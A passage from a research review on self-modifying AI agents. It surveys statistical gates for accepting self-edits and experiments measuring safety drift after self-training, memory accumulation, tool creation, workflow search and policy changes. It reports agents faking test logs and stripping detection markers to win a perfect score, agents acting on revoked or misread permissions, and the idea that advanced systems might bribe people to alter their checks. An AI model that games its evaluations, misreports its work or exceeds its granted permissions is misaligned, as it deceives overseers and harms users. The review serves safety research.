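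An agent can cross this boundary through steps that each look like an improvement. Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose utility rewards a closer fit to its data and includes a small bonus for capacity. Each increase in capacity provably raises its utility, so it keeps adding more. They add that the bonus isn't necessary, since any policy that permits unlimited growth can have the same effect.

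On a physical computer, the condition always holds. A machine with M bits of memory can store at most 2ᴹ different rules, and labelling k examples in every possible way takes 2ᵏ rules, so the VC dimension can't exceed M. What matters in practice is how large the limit is compared with the amount of data. The paper addresses this with its two-gate rule, under which a modification must pass both of these tests:

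1. The error on n validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ.
2. The new class must stay within a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K.

The margin τ is the improvement that the designers insist on, and ε allows for chance:

ε = c √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every rule in the family is within ε of its true error. The new rule may look better by up to ε by chance, and the old one worse by up to ε, so the first test contains 2ε. Every accepted modification then reduces the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of modifications. For example, if the error starts at 30%, can't fall below 10% and must drop by at least one percentage point each time, the agent will accept at most 20 modifications.

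Wang and colleagues don't state the constant c. If it is 1, then K = 50, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000 validation examples give ε = √(52.996/10,000), or about 0.073, so a modification would have to cut the measured error by 14.6 percentage points plus τ. With a million validation examples, the requirement falls to 1.5 points plus τ.

The paper's experiment used K = 31 and only 60 validation examples. With c = 1, a modification would have had to cut the error by about 150 percentage points, which is impossible. The experiment instead used c = 0.10, which makes ε about 0.075, too small for the guarantee to hold. Even for one fixed rule with a true error of 40%, the error measured on 60 examples will be off by more than 0.075 almost a quarter of the time. The guarantee allows only a 5% chance of a deviation that large across all the rules together. The two-gate agent finished with a test loss of 0.350,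 against 0.409 for an agent that accepted any enlargement that didn't worsen its fit to the training data. This supports using a cap and a margin, but the second agent is a weak baseline, and the experiment didn't use the margin the theorem requires.

Large neural networks require far more validation examples. Wang and colleagues suggest W log W as a measure of capacity for a common type of network with W adjustable weights, again up to a constant. A network with a billion weights would have a K of about 20 billion, and reducing ε to 0.01 would take some 200 trillion validation examples. An agent needs fewer examples if its weights are frozen and it can edit only a short text. A file of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ versions, so K is at most 8,000 if the agent's answers are otherwise fixed. With K at 8,000, the same ε would still require about 80 million examples.

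The theorem concerns a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, and a system can lose that guarantee and still perform well on the data it receives. Practitioners may object that large networks often work well on new data despite having far more capacity than the theory recommends. Wang and colleagues accept this for a single network but argue that the risk compounds when an agent enlarges itself hundreds of times. Their evidence for compounding is the small experiment with the weak opponent.

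The proof also assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source. A self-modifying agent's actions may change that source. Once customers hear that the refund agent is generous, more of them will ask for money, and a validation set collected last year will no longer represent them. A modification could then pass both gates and still make the agent worse at its current work, and no calculation from the old examples can rule this out.

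### Statistics instead of proof

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed estimating and minimising the probability of failure where ethical properties are too hard to prove. Wu and colleagues apply a similar idea to the Gödel machine by replacing its proof that a rewrite is useful with a statistical test. The designers choose a total risk δ for the agent's whole life. Each test k gets a share αₖ, the highest chance it may have of approving a modification that brings no improvement. If the shares add up to no more than δ, then

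P(the agent ever adopts a non-improving modification) ≤ δ

One suitable choice is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 0.05, the first test is allowed an error probability of 0.025 and the tenth about 0.00045, so later modifications need stronger evidence. In one simulated setting, a real improvement passed 28.7% of the time at an error level of 0.05 and 4.6% of the time at the tenth test's level.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program for numerical integration that adjusted its own settings, using 36 problems for which they could calculate the true effect of every change. When the program adopted any change that looked good on eight samples, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. With the statistical gate, none did. The gate used about 8.9 times as many evaluations and raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%. A simpler rule that tested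 each change at the 5% level, with no lifetime budget, also made no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations than the gate. The experiment supports testing changes on fresh data, but it gives no evidence that the lifetime budget was needed.

They also ran a short trial with an image classifier. The first modification raised accuracy by 11.9 points on fresh samples, and the system adopted it. The second, trained from the adopted version, had gained 0.4 points during development but showed no gain on fresh samples, so the system rejected it. Two decisions are too few to estimate an error rate.

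The guarantee assumes that the score and the source of the test data stay the same, and that the agent can't alter the tests, the data or the record of how much risk it has used. Wu and colleagues call this the protected verification layer. Goertzel doubts that such protection would last with systems at or above human level, since they could persuade or bribe people to change the parts they can't change themselves. Whether he is right depends on people and security as much as on software, and the theorem doesn't cover that question.

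A gate that guards against any error at all may approve almost nothing. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several gates on agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflow while the underlying language model stays frozen. Two gates of the kind that Wu and colleagues propose accepted three updates between them across all 60 of their runs. The paper's own method, TRUST, limits the expected share of harmful updates among those accepted:

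E[harmful accepted updates / all accepted updates] ≤ q

In the main experiments, q was 0.30 and "harmful" meant a loss of at least 10 points, so the theorem guaranteed only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates would be that bad. TRUST did much better than this, with only 2.78% of its accepted updates bringing no improvement, compared with 45.59% for a greedy gate that accepted any update with a higher validation score. But TRUST also accepted only 11% to 21% of the real improvements, depending on the task and model. Its agents gained 24.8 points on average over 30 rounds, while those with the greedy gate gained about 23.6. The greedy gate's many bad updates therefore did little lasting damage here, although its agents lost more points along the way.

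TRUST reuses validation examples, and an agent that has seen its earlier results may adapt to those particular examples. The proof assumes a limit on this effect. At the setting used, it assumes that an update that really loses 10 points still shows an average loss of at least 8 on the reused examples. The paper gives no method for finding the right limit from data, and the choice matters. In one setting, without any correction for reuse, 23% of accepted updates brought no improvement. With a correction three times the usual size, that share fell to zero.

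All these theorems rest on premises that have to be checked empirically. A Gödel machine's improvement depends on its axioms being true, and a statistical gate depends on future tasks resembling its test data. The theorems are still useful, because it is easier to measure how much reused examples inflate a score than to find out directly whether an agent will keep serving its designers. However, these measurements may not stay valid. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a change to the mechanism of improvement may invalidate earlier verification. If an agent can rewrite the code it uses to modify itself, somebody has to check the premises again after each rewrite.

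## Experiments that measure behaviour before and after self-modification

Researchers have measured agents' behaviour before and after the agents rewrote their own code, retrained their own weights, collected memories or rearranged their workflows. In most of these studies the agents became less cautious, but the size and speed of the change varied widely.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

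The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, can build new versions from any agent in its archive, even one with a low score. A typical modification adds a better tool for viewing files.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of its work with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports that the system's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Systems without self-improvement or without the archive did worse. Because the final scores come from the best of many versions, part of the gain is probably luck. Luck can't explain all of it, because an agent improved with one language model also did better with two others, and one improved only on Python problems also did better in Rust, C++ and Go.

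Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a forecaster who judged each branch by its latest score might have dismissed the branch that eventually produced that agent.

The system also gamed its tests. Some agents wrote fake logs showing that their code had passed tests they never ran. These logs became part of the text the agents worked from, so they carried on as if the code worked. The researchers then asked the system to fix this problem. They added markers to the record of tool use, wrote a function that used the markers to detect false reports, and scored the system on the result. The system found real solutions in many cases, but in others it removed the markers against explicit instructions, and one version that did this got a perfect score.

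The researchers noticed because the archive records every change, so they could trace the perfect score to the edit that caused it. The before and after scores alone would have suggested complete success. Such a comparison is therefore informative only if the agent can't alter the measurement, an assumption that the statistical guarantees of Wu and colleagues also require. Sakana AI describes this case as easy to detect, but a long lineage of obscure edits would be harder to check.

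### Agents that retrain themselves

Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after Absolute-Zero training, in which the models trained on coding tasks they invented themselves. The first three columns of results show the percentage of harmful requests that the model handled safely, and the last shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that it refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
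|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every figure fell, although the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. On the three general benchmarks, the falls ranged from 2.7 to 11.6 points. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, so chance in the selection of requests can't explain the 6-point fall there. But these are small models, and they handled about a third of the HarmBench requests unsafely even before self-training. Two were base models, which lack the later training that usually teaches a model to refuse. Shao and colleagues also found a decline in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, after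 it trained on planning tasks in environments that a language model generated.

To track the decline, they trained two of the 7B models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. The smoothed curves slope downwards, so the decline looks gradual enough to extrapolate. From the first 100 steps, someone could reasonably have guessed that the models would be less safe after 200.

It would have been harder to guess how much less safe the models would become. HarmBench has 400 requests, so each measurement has a standard error of about 2.4 points, though reusing the same requests removes some of this error. If the whole decline was about as large as in the table, it came to only 0.2 to 0.35 points per interval. The paper shows one run per model, with a curve fitted to the finished data, and doesn't test a forecast.

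SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, practises on tasks that become harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues tested it before and after this training on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks. The share of cases in which it completed the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In one case, it refused before training to put a horrific picture into a video meant to frighten people on social media, but made the video afterwards.

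The changes differed widely between types of task. The rate of unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving captchas. These figures are rough because there were only about 14 cases of each type, and some of the percentages imply that the number of scored cases differed between the two tests. An agent that gets better at using a computer may complete more harmful tasks without being any more willing to attempt them. Shao and colleagues partly address this by scoring unsafe intentions separately, and those scores also rose for most types of task.

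### Noise and missing controls

None of these tests shows whether self-training caused the changes in behaviour or whether any further training would have had the same effect. To find out, researchers would have to train the same starting models for the same length of time on data that people had chosen. In a related experiment, described in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and the agents kept 84% of their safety gains. No agent modified itself, but the result shows that further training doesn't always undo most of a model's caution.

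Measurement error can also look like a loss of safety. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, another small open model, three rounds of self-training on mathematics problems and compared it with an untrained copy on the same tests. On ten prompts that a cautious model should refuse, self-training seemed to reduce refusals by 10 points. With 50 prompts, the drop disappeared. Three repetitions gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. Nearly all the declines on the general benchmarks in the table are smaller than that, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

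The untrained copy's results also changed when Xu and colleagues tested it twice on 200 mathematics problems. On the second test, it failed nine problems it had solved on the first and solved six it had failed. They had used greedy decoding, which should make a model give the same answer every time but doesn't always do so when a server handles many requests together. Shao and colleagues used the same setting for most of their tests of self-trained models. This source of error is too small to explain the falls of about 30 points in refusals of malicious code, but it could affect the smallest declines.

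Chance affects the training as well. When Xu and colleagues ran one self-training method three times with different random seeds, accuracy rose by 4.0 points in one run and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points in the other two. Shao and colleagues tested only one trained version of each model, so we can't tell from their figures how much another run would have differed.

### Agents that learn from memory

Shao and colleagues found the largest fall in refusals in SE-Agent, a coding agent whose weights never changed. SE-Agent, which is a different system from SEAgent, summarises strategies from its past work. The researchers ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, for three rounds on 50 software problems, and then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that achieve their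 aim, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor fully complied.

However, the agent's instructions changed along with its memory. In the first test they described it only as a helpful coding assistant, and in the second they added that it could learn from earlier successful tasks and use their strategies. Some of the fall may be due to this encouragement. A test with the new instructions and an empty memory would have shown how much.

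Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a similar effect with a better control. They gave seven models memories of harmless tasks on websites and in simulated households, then tested them on harmful tasks. Attack success rates rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's attack success rate on browser tasks was 37% without memories, 51% with them and 38% with the extra instructions. Across all ten comparisons of this kind, the extra instructions changed the rate by no more than 3.3 points.

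Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the agent followed a remembered procedure when it should have refused. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memories mainly helped the agent put its actions in the right format. In those cases the agent had seemed safe without the memories because it couldn't complete the task, so part of the measured loss of safety reflected a gain in competence.

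To study misleading memories, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes and three past failures, followed by a new request. Seven models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. The experiment shows that models will follow misleading memories, but because the researchers wrote the memories, it doesn't show how often an agent would collect such memories by itself.

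The simulated refund agent did build its own memory, over 100 rounds. Shao and colleagues gave it ten test questions every ten rounds, and its behaviour was stable until it suddenly became much worse at round 60. This was a single run, and with ten questions the smallest change they could detect was 10 points. The paper's example of the scoring instructions for its simulations, which is about selling a drone, tells the customer to give high marks only if the agent lies about the product. Feedback like that largely determines that the agent's behaviour will get worse, but not when.

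### New tools and workflows

To study tools that agents write for themselves, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as a script for unpacking archives, and the second made careless use of that tool dangerous. On average, the eight models tested handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The study did not compare them with agents that had no stored tool, so it isn't a before-and-after measurement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the results, was also one of the eight models tested and had the lowest unsafe rate, at 56%.

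They also tested whether agents would adopt dangerous tools that other people had written. They made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. Even the most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. This test also has no earlier measurement to compare against, so it doesn't show drift, but it does show a weakness that self-modification could expose.

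The workflow experiment measured behaviour both before and after the modification. AFlow started with a workflow in which Qwen2.5-72B answered each request once. It then searched for 20 rounds for workflows that did better on ordinary programming problems, and arrived at one that makes three independent attempts and chooses among them. On RedCode-Gen, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The step that chooses could favour a more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more harmful one, even though nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

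### What the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for each kind of change. For one self-trained model, additional safety training recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points it had lost on HarmBench. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety reminder to AFlow's choosing step raised its refusal rate only from 5.6% to 13.1%.

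The remedy for malicious projects worked much better. When the instructions asked agents to assess a project's safety before packaging it, the most cautious model's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69%. This suggests that the model could often detect the danger but hadn't been checking for it.

Remedies may have side effects that a safety score doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals in an agent's memory limited the rise in attack success, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. A company that tested the agent only on harmful requests would count this as a success and miss the drop in usefulness.

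### An index of drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, claim that researchers can measure drift and hold it down while a system improves. They gave Qwen3-8B 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question answering, and had it revise each answer up to 20 times using feedback. Their Goal Drift Index measures how far the latest answer has moved from the first one:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

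The meaning term is the distance between numerical representations of the two answers. The distribution term compares recent answers as a group with the original ones, the structure term compares features such as length and number of lines, and the vocabulary term compares word frequencies. Revision stops if the index passes 0.44. Its average stayed between 0.32 and 0.354, while quality scores rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness.

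Repeatedly revising one answer is closer to using more computation on it than to self-modification, since the model's weights stay the same. The index also measures how much an answer changes, not whether the change is good or bad. Correcting a badly wrong answer could raise the index a lot, while changing a refund limit from $50 to $500 would hardly affect it. On the truthfulness tasks, the separate checks found 170 violations, including 91 fabrications, while the average index stayed below its limit.

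Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the limit to match human judgements of drift on a small calibration set, which the paper describes as six tasks in one place and 18 in another. They report no comparison with human judgements on new tasks, which they would need to validate the index. The study also has no run without the safeguards, so it can't show that they reduced drift. The averages are low partly because the stopping rule ends a run once the index gets too high. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 91.5% in one passage and 27.5% in another. The study therefore doesn't establish that the index detects departures from the designers' goals, or that the safeguards prevent them.

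### Direction and size

Most of the agents in these experiments became less cautious, so predicting this beforehand wouldn't have taken much skill. Researchers who look for harm may also be more likely to publish when they find it. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports declines through changes to models, memories, tools and workflows, but it adds little independent support because it repeats earlier results, including the SEAgent figures. It leaves open whether a self-modifying system can preserve a safety property over many cycles without human input.

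Safety declined in a different pattern in each experiment, so the shape of the curve in one would not have predicted the others. Safety fell gradually during Absolute-Zero training and abruptly in the refund simulation. When Zhao and colleagues let agents add to their memories as they worked, attack success rose sharply at first and then levelled off, although safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

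Even repeated runs of the same system can fail at different times. In one self-training method that Xu and colleagues tried, the model rewarded itself for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. All three runs ended with the model repeating itself endlessly, but this began after one update in one run, two in another and three in the last, although all of them used the same data in the same order. In one run, the accuracy of the majority answers rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the final collapse, so someone watching only that measure would have expected the model to improve.

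None of these studies tested a forecast made in advance, so they can't show whether anyone could have predicted the size of the changes. The AFlow result suggests that such predictions may sometimes be possible. The original workflow refused 36.3% of requests for malicious code. If the new workflow always chose an answer over a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did. If the attempts were also independent and each refused at the original rate, the agent would refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests. The observed rate was 5.6%.

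This calculation was made after the result was known, and the close match may be partly luck. The attempts were probably not independent, since a request refused in one attempt is more likely to be refused in the others. The calculation also requires knowing which workflow the search would choose, and the search chose it for its programming score. But a company could do the same calculation after the search proposes a workflow and before the agent adopts it. Predicting the effect of a known modification may be much easier than predicting which modifications a system will make.

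## Experiments that change the conditions after an agent has passed its tests

In the experiments described so far, the agents changed while the rules they were supposed to follow stayed the same. In practice the rules change too, and a modification that passed every test may become wrong when a company rewrites its refund policy or a supplier alters how its software handles permissions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Hyperagents, recreated this situation in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They had language models optimise small programs over several generations, tested each version, and then introduced a rule that the tests had never covered.

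### A permission that the program remembers

The programs carry out requests only for people who currently have permission. The first program in each lineage, called the founder, looks up the permission before every action. This is correct but resource-intensive, since the experiment counts each lookup as 12 units.

An obvious way to save work is to store the result of a permission lookup. Each person holds a token, a kind of digital pass, whose version number changes whenever somebody edits its permissions. Reading the number takes only 1 unit, so a program can look up the permission once and repeat the lookup only if the number has changed. For ten requests from the same person, this reduces the total used for checking from 120 units to about 21.

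The shortcut is safe under the original rules but can fail once a new rule allows people to delegate permission. Suppose a manager passes her access on to an assistant, and the company later revokes the manager's access. The assistant's access lapses too, but the version number on the assistant's token stays the same because nobody has edited the token. The optimised program finds the number unchanged and keeps acting on the assistant's requests, while the founder looks up the permission again and refuses them.

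In each generation, a fixed editor receives a program with its test results and writes two new versions. The current program and the new versions then go through a validation gate. If w is the program in use and g is the generation, the choice is:

- w₉ = the best program that passes, if any program passes
- w₉ = w₉₋₁, the current program, if none passes

where the subscript 9 stands for any generation g. "Best" usually means cheapest to run. The second line is the keep rule, and its weakness is that the current program may be one of those that have just failed.

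The test environment records every action itself, so a program can't conceal an unauthorised one. A program also can't succeed by refusing everything, because full correctness requires completing the permitted requests. The editors were told to reduce costs while preserving all the rules, so nobody had asked for weaker security.

### What the old tests missed

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 lineages, 12 for each combination of three editors and two kinds of new rule. One new rule was delegation. The other gave resources a security classification that could rise above a token's clearance while the token stayed the same. They ran each lineage for four generations with the full set of original tests before adding the new rule.

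Under the new rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs took unauthorised actions in 22 of 24 lineages. None of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs did, but they tended to leave permitted work undone. The paper's totals imply that at least 19 of Sonnet's 24 programs made errors of some kind. Qwen3 Coder's programs all stayed correct, as did all 72 founders.

In another part of the study, the rules stayed the same for 12 generations, and all 288 lineages that had full validation from the start finished with programs that were correct on hidden tests. Those hidden tests used new examples of familiar situations. Passing the original tests was therefore good evidence about situations of the same kinds, but it didn't predict behaviour under a rule that introduced a new kind.

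The editors' records under unchanged rules would also have been a poor guide. In another experiment with 66 lineages per editor, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were correct in every generation, while Qwen3 Coder's were unsafe at the end of 33 lineages. A forecaster who ranked the editors on these results would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do best under the new rule and Qwen3 Coder to do worst. However, the two experiments used different tasks, which may explain some of the reversal.

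Anyone who had already tried the new rule could have predicted the failures much more easily. Zhang and colleagues ran the 72 lineages in two batches, and GPT-5.6 Sol's programs became unsafe in 7 of 8 lineages in the first batch and 15 of 16 in the second. A forecaster who had seen the first batch and given each lineage in the second a 7/8 chance of failure would have had a Brier score of (15 × 0.125² + 0.875²)/16, or about 0.06. Nobody made this forecast at the time, and it concerns more lineages of the same kind, but it suggests that the failures were regular and that the difficulty lay in knowing which rule was coming.

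The founders all survived because they used the official permission lookup, which the experimenters had updated to reflect the new rule, so their perfect record does not show that they could handle other changes. In a separate test, a new requirement for receipts invalidated every existing program in 24 lineages, including the founders. From each of the 72 lineages, the researchers also took the latest program that had passed all the original tests, and 20 of these programs were unsafe under the new rule.

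### Scores from before the change

Once the tests included the new rule, repair was usually quick. Lineages that kept editing the current program and testing the results were safe again by the next generation. Among lineages that chose programs from an archive using stored scores, 22 stayed unsafe for all six remaining generations. In 123 of these 132 unsafe generations, the editor had just produced a new program that passed the current tests, but the loop didn't select it.

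Re-testing helped only when it applied to the program that would run. When the researchers re-tested the programs that the editor used as starting points, but still chose which program to run by its old score, all 22 lineages remained unsafe. When they re-tested programs before running them, no lineage remained unsafe. This added about 23% to the number of tests.

They then looked for the same problem in existing self-improvement software. They ran 48 lineages with OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, or with components of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and introduced the new rule after eight rounds of editing. With stored scores, 22 lineages kept running an unsafe program through round 100, although each had a correct program in its archive. GPT-5.6 Sol was the editor in all 22, so its proportion was again 22 of 24.

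In one lineage, the system kept choosing a program from round 3 because nothing had updated its stored score of 0.108. Under the new rule, that program scored zero, and the archive already contained correct programs from rounds 9 and 13. When the researchers refreshed the scores, the system switched to the program from round 13 before the editor had written any new code.

Refreshing the scores reduced the number of unsafe lineages from 22 to 0 on the study's main tests. The researchers also wrote separate tests, never used for selection, that combined events in new ways. After 60 rounds, 3 of the 48 lineages with refreshed scores were unsafe on these tests, compared with 25 of those with stored scores. One of the three programs saved a decision for each request but kept a single version number for all requests. Checking request A updated the number, which made the old decision about request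 B look current.

In a longer run of 100 rounds, the system re-tested archived programs before choosing among them, but 8 of the 48 lineages still failed the separate tests at some point. One lineage was correct at round 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93, each time because of different code. An operator who re-tests can be confident that the running program passes the current tests, but can't predict from this which program will be running thirty rounds later, or whether it will handle a combination of events that the tests omit.

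Which editor failed also depended on the task. In 24 lineages built around Casbin, a real program for enforcing access policies, stored scores again left 12 unsafe, but this time the failures came from Sonnet's programs. The pattern of GPT making unsafe programs and Sonnet making overcautious ones therefore did not hold across tasks.

### When every proposal fails

Failed repairs, like stale scores, can allow a known failure to continue. Zhang and colleagues collected 42 programs that had become unsafe under unchanged rules, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet to propose two repairs each for every program. On the first attempt, both of GPT-5.6 Sol's repairs failed for 6 programs, and both of Sonnet's failed for 8. In all these cases, the keep rule left the unsafe program running, while a fallback rule that restored the founder ended the unsafe behaviour.

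This difference follows from the definitions, since the keep rule has to keep the current program when nothing passes. More usefully, the results show that capable editors fairly often leave the loop with no passing program when they start from a broken one. This can also persist. In the experiment with 66 lineages per editor, full testing began at generation 4, and the loop went on to run unsafe programs in 346 generations, 345 of them with Qwen3 Coder. Each time, it had tested the current program and both proposals, rejected all three, and run the current program again.

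Restoring the founder works only if the founder is still correct. No existing program met the receipt requirement, so the safe choice was to pause. The editors produced a working program within one generation in 23 of the 24 lineages and within two in the other. During this period, the keep rule led to one unsafe generation, while the alternative rule paused. The drawback of pausing is that people with permission also have to wait.

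### Where a repair starts

The researchers also used the 42 failed programs to test whether it matters which code the editor revises. The editors that had produced the failures (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) tried to repair them for six generations, with the keep rule in force. At the end, 14 of the 42 lineages were still unsafe when the editors revised the current program, compared with one when they revised the founder. Qwen3 Coder showed the largest difference, while Devstral 2 repaired all its programs with both methods. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet as editors, at most one lineage remained unsafe under either method.

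So the probability of recovery depends on the editor and on the code it starts from, even when the failure and the test results are identical. A forecaster would need to know both. The 42 programs can't be used to estimate how often failures arise, because the researchers selected only programs that had failed.

Programs could be optimised and still remain correct. In the 288 lineages with full validation from the start, the final programs needed 43.4% less computation to run than the founders on average. The reduction was 43.5% in another 288 lineages that used validated rollback, which restores an older program only if it passes the current tests. All the final programs in both groups were correct. A looser procedure, which used only some of the tests for the first three generations and kept building on the current program, reduced computation by 60.9%, but only 193 of its 288 final programs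 were correct.

These savings exclude the cost of testing. If each version handled only one batch of work, testing would cost more than the optimisation saved. With 100 batches per version, total costs were about 35% to 37% below the founder's.

Falling costs were a weak warning sign of unsafe behaviour. On tasks where programs had to obtain a user's consent, the program became cheaper in 60 of 61 changes from safe to unsafe behaviour. But in another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced costs on such tasks by 75.8% without any unsafe behaviour, so a large saving doesn't show that a program has dropped a necessary check.

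All the main experiments concern authorisation, where a written rule determines whether an action is allowed. The experimenters chose new rules that an agent would miss if it relied on a remembered permission. The figure of 22 in 24 therefore doesn't estimate how often an ordinary change of policy would cause a self-modifying agent to fail. The experimenters also kept the editors fixed and assumed that the tests classified behaviour correctly.

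In a trial with airline and retail service agents, self-modification did not make the agents measurably more likely to act on consent that a user had withdrawn. The researchers took conversations in which a user withdrew consent, added some neutral exchanges, and recorded what the agents proposed next. With four neutral exchanges, the agents proposed an unauthorised change in 42 of 224 cases before self-modification and 40 of 224 after six generations. With twelve, the figures were 21 and 17.

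### Permissions, markets and other changing conditions

Memory can cause a similar failure without any optimised code. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) gave agents long histories in which managers granted, narrowed and revoked permissions. In one case, a buyer could order lunches and coffee from a caterer until an amendment limited the permission to lunches. A routine accounting record later listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent copied this category into its memory as if it were a permission and then ordered refreshments.

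Agents that updated structured memories step by step took the unauthorised action in 27.7% of cases on average, compared with 0.8% for agents that wrote the same kind of memory once from the full history. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three steps reduced the rate to 4.3%. But this benefit could disappear quickly. In a small purchasing trial, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading records, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Cerruti and colleagues also found a counterpart to the keep rule. If an update failed its format checks twice, the system kept the old memory, so a revocation in the rejected update never took effect.

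Unsafe behaviour may persist after its cause is removed. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents complete unsafe tasks and save what they learned as reusable skills. The researchers then cleared the session, including the unsafe instruction, and gave the agents harmless tasks. The harm carried over in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method. Checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them cut the rate of harm from 21.3% to 4.0%.

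Other experiments test whether agents can learn the new rule. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from three episodes of simulated trading, then reversed the relation the agents had learned and gave them two more episodes. After correction for multiple comparisons, no method adapted reliably better than an agent that stored nothing. In a related test, validation agreed with performance on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but mainly by accepting fewer updates. These results do not bear directly on safety because the experiments measured trading performance.

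Agents did better when somebody told them the new rule. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an authoritative correction to an earlier fact or procedure, then tested whether they used the new version in later tasks. An agent running on the model GLM-5.1 scored 0.90 with access to its stored experience and 0.53 without it. Some gain was inevitable, because an agent without the stored correction could not know about it. But the result shows that persistent memory can preserve an updated rule as well as an outdated one.

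An agent can also err by discarding too much. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, point out that a new permission rule may overwrite an older one that still applies to a different organisation. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lost geometry skills after their tasks shifted to number theory. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether an agent will keep the rules that still apply, as well as whether it will abandon those that have lapsed.

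Outdated approvals have already caused problems in products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories from three deployed agent products and found five in which an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. *SoK* (2026), an overview of agent skills, describes proactive detection of this kind of drift as "largely absent from current systems".

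Most of these experiments used a fixed editor. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) instead used Hyperagents, whose editor can rewrite itself, and evolved them on tasks where skipping a particular security check was legitimate. In both runs, the editor turned this permission into a standing instruction within three generations, and the resulting agents wrote insecure code for other tasks. Pu and colleagues note that the insecure behaviour persisted after further evolution on a clean set of tasks. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen, or to tell whether an editable editor makes such behaviour harder to remove than a fixed one.

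## Experiments that compare forecasts with outcomes

In a direct test of predictability, someone records a forecast before the system changes, and researchers then compare the forecast with the result. None of the experiments described so far did this. The studies that have done so concern either changes to an agent's code or changes to a model's weights.

### Forecasting the effect of a code change

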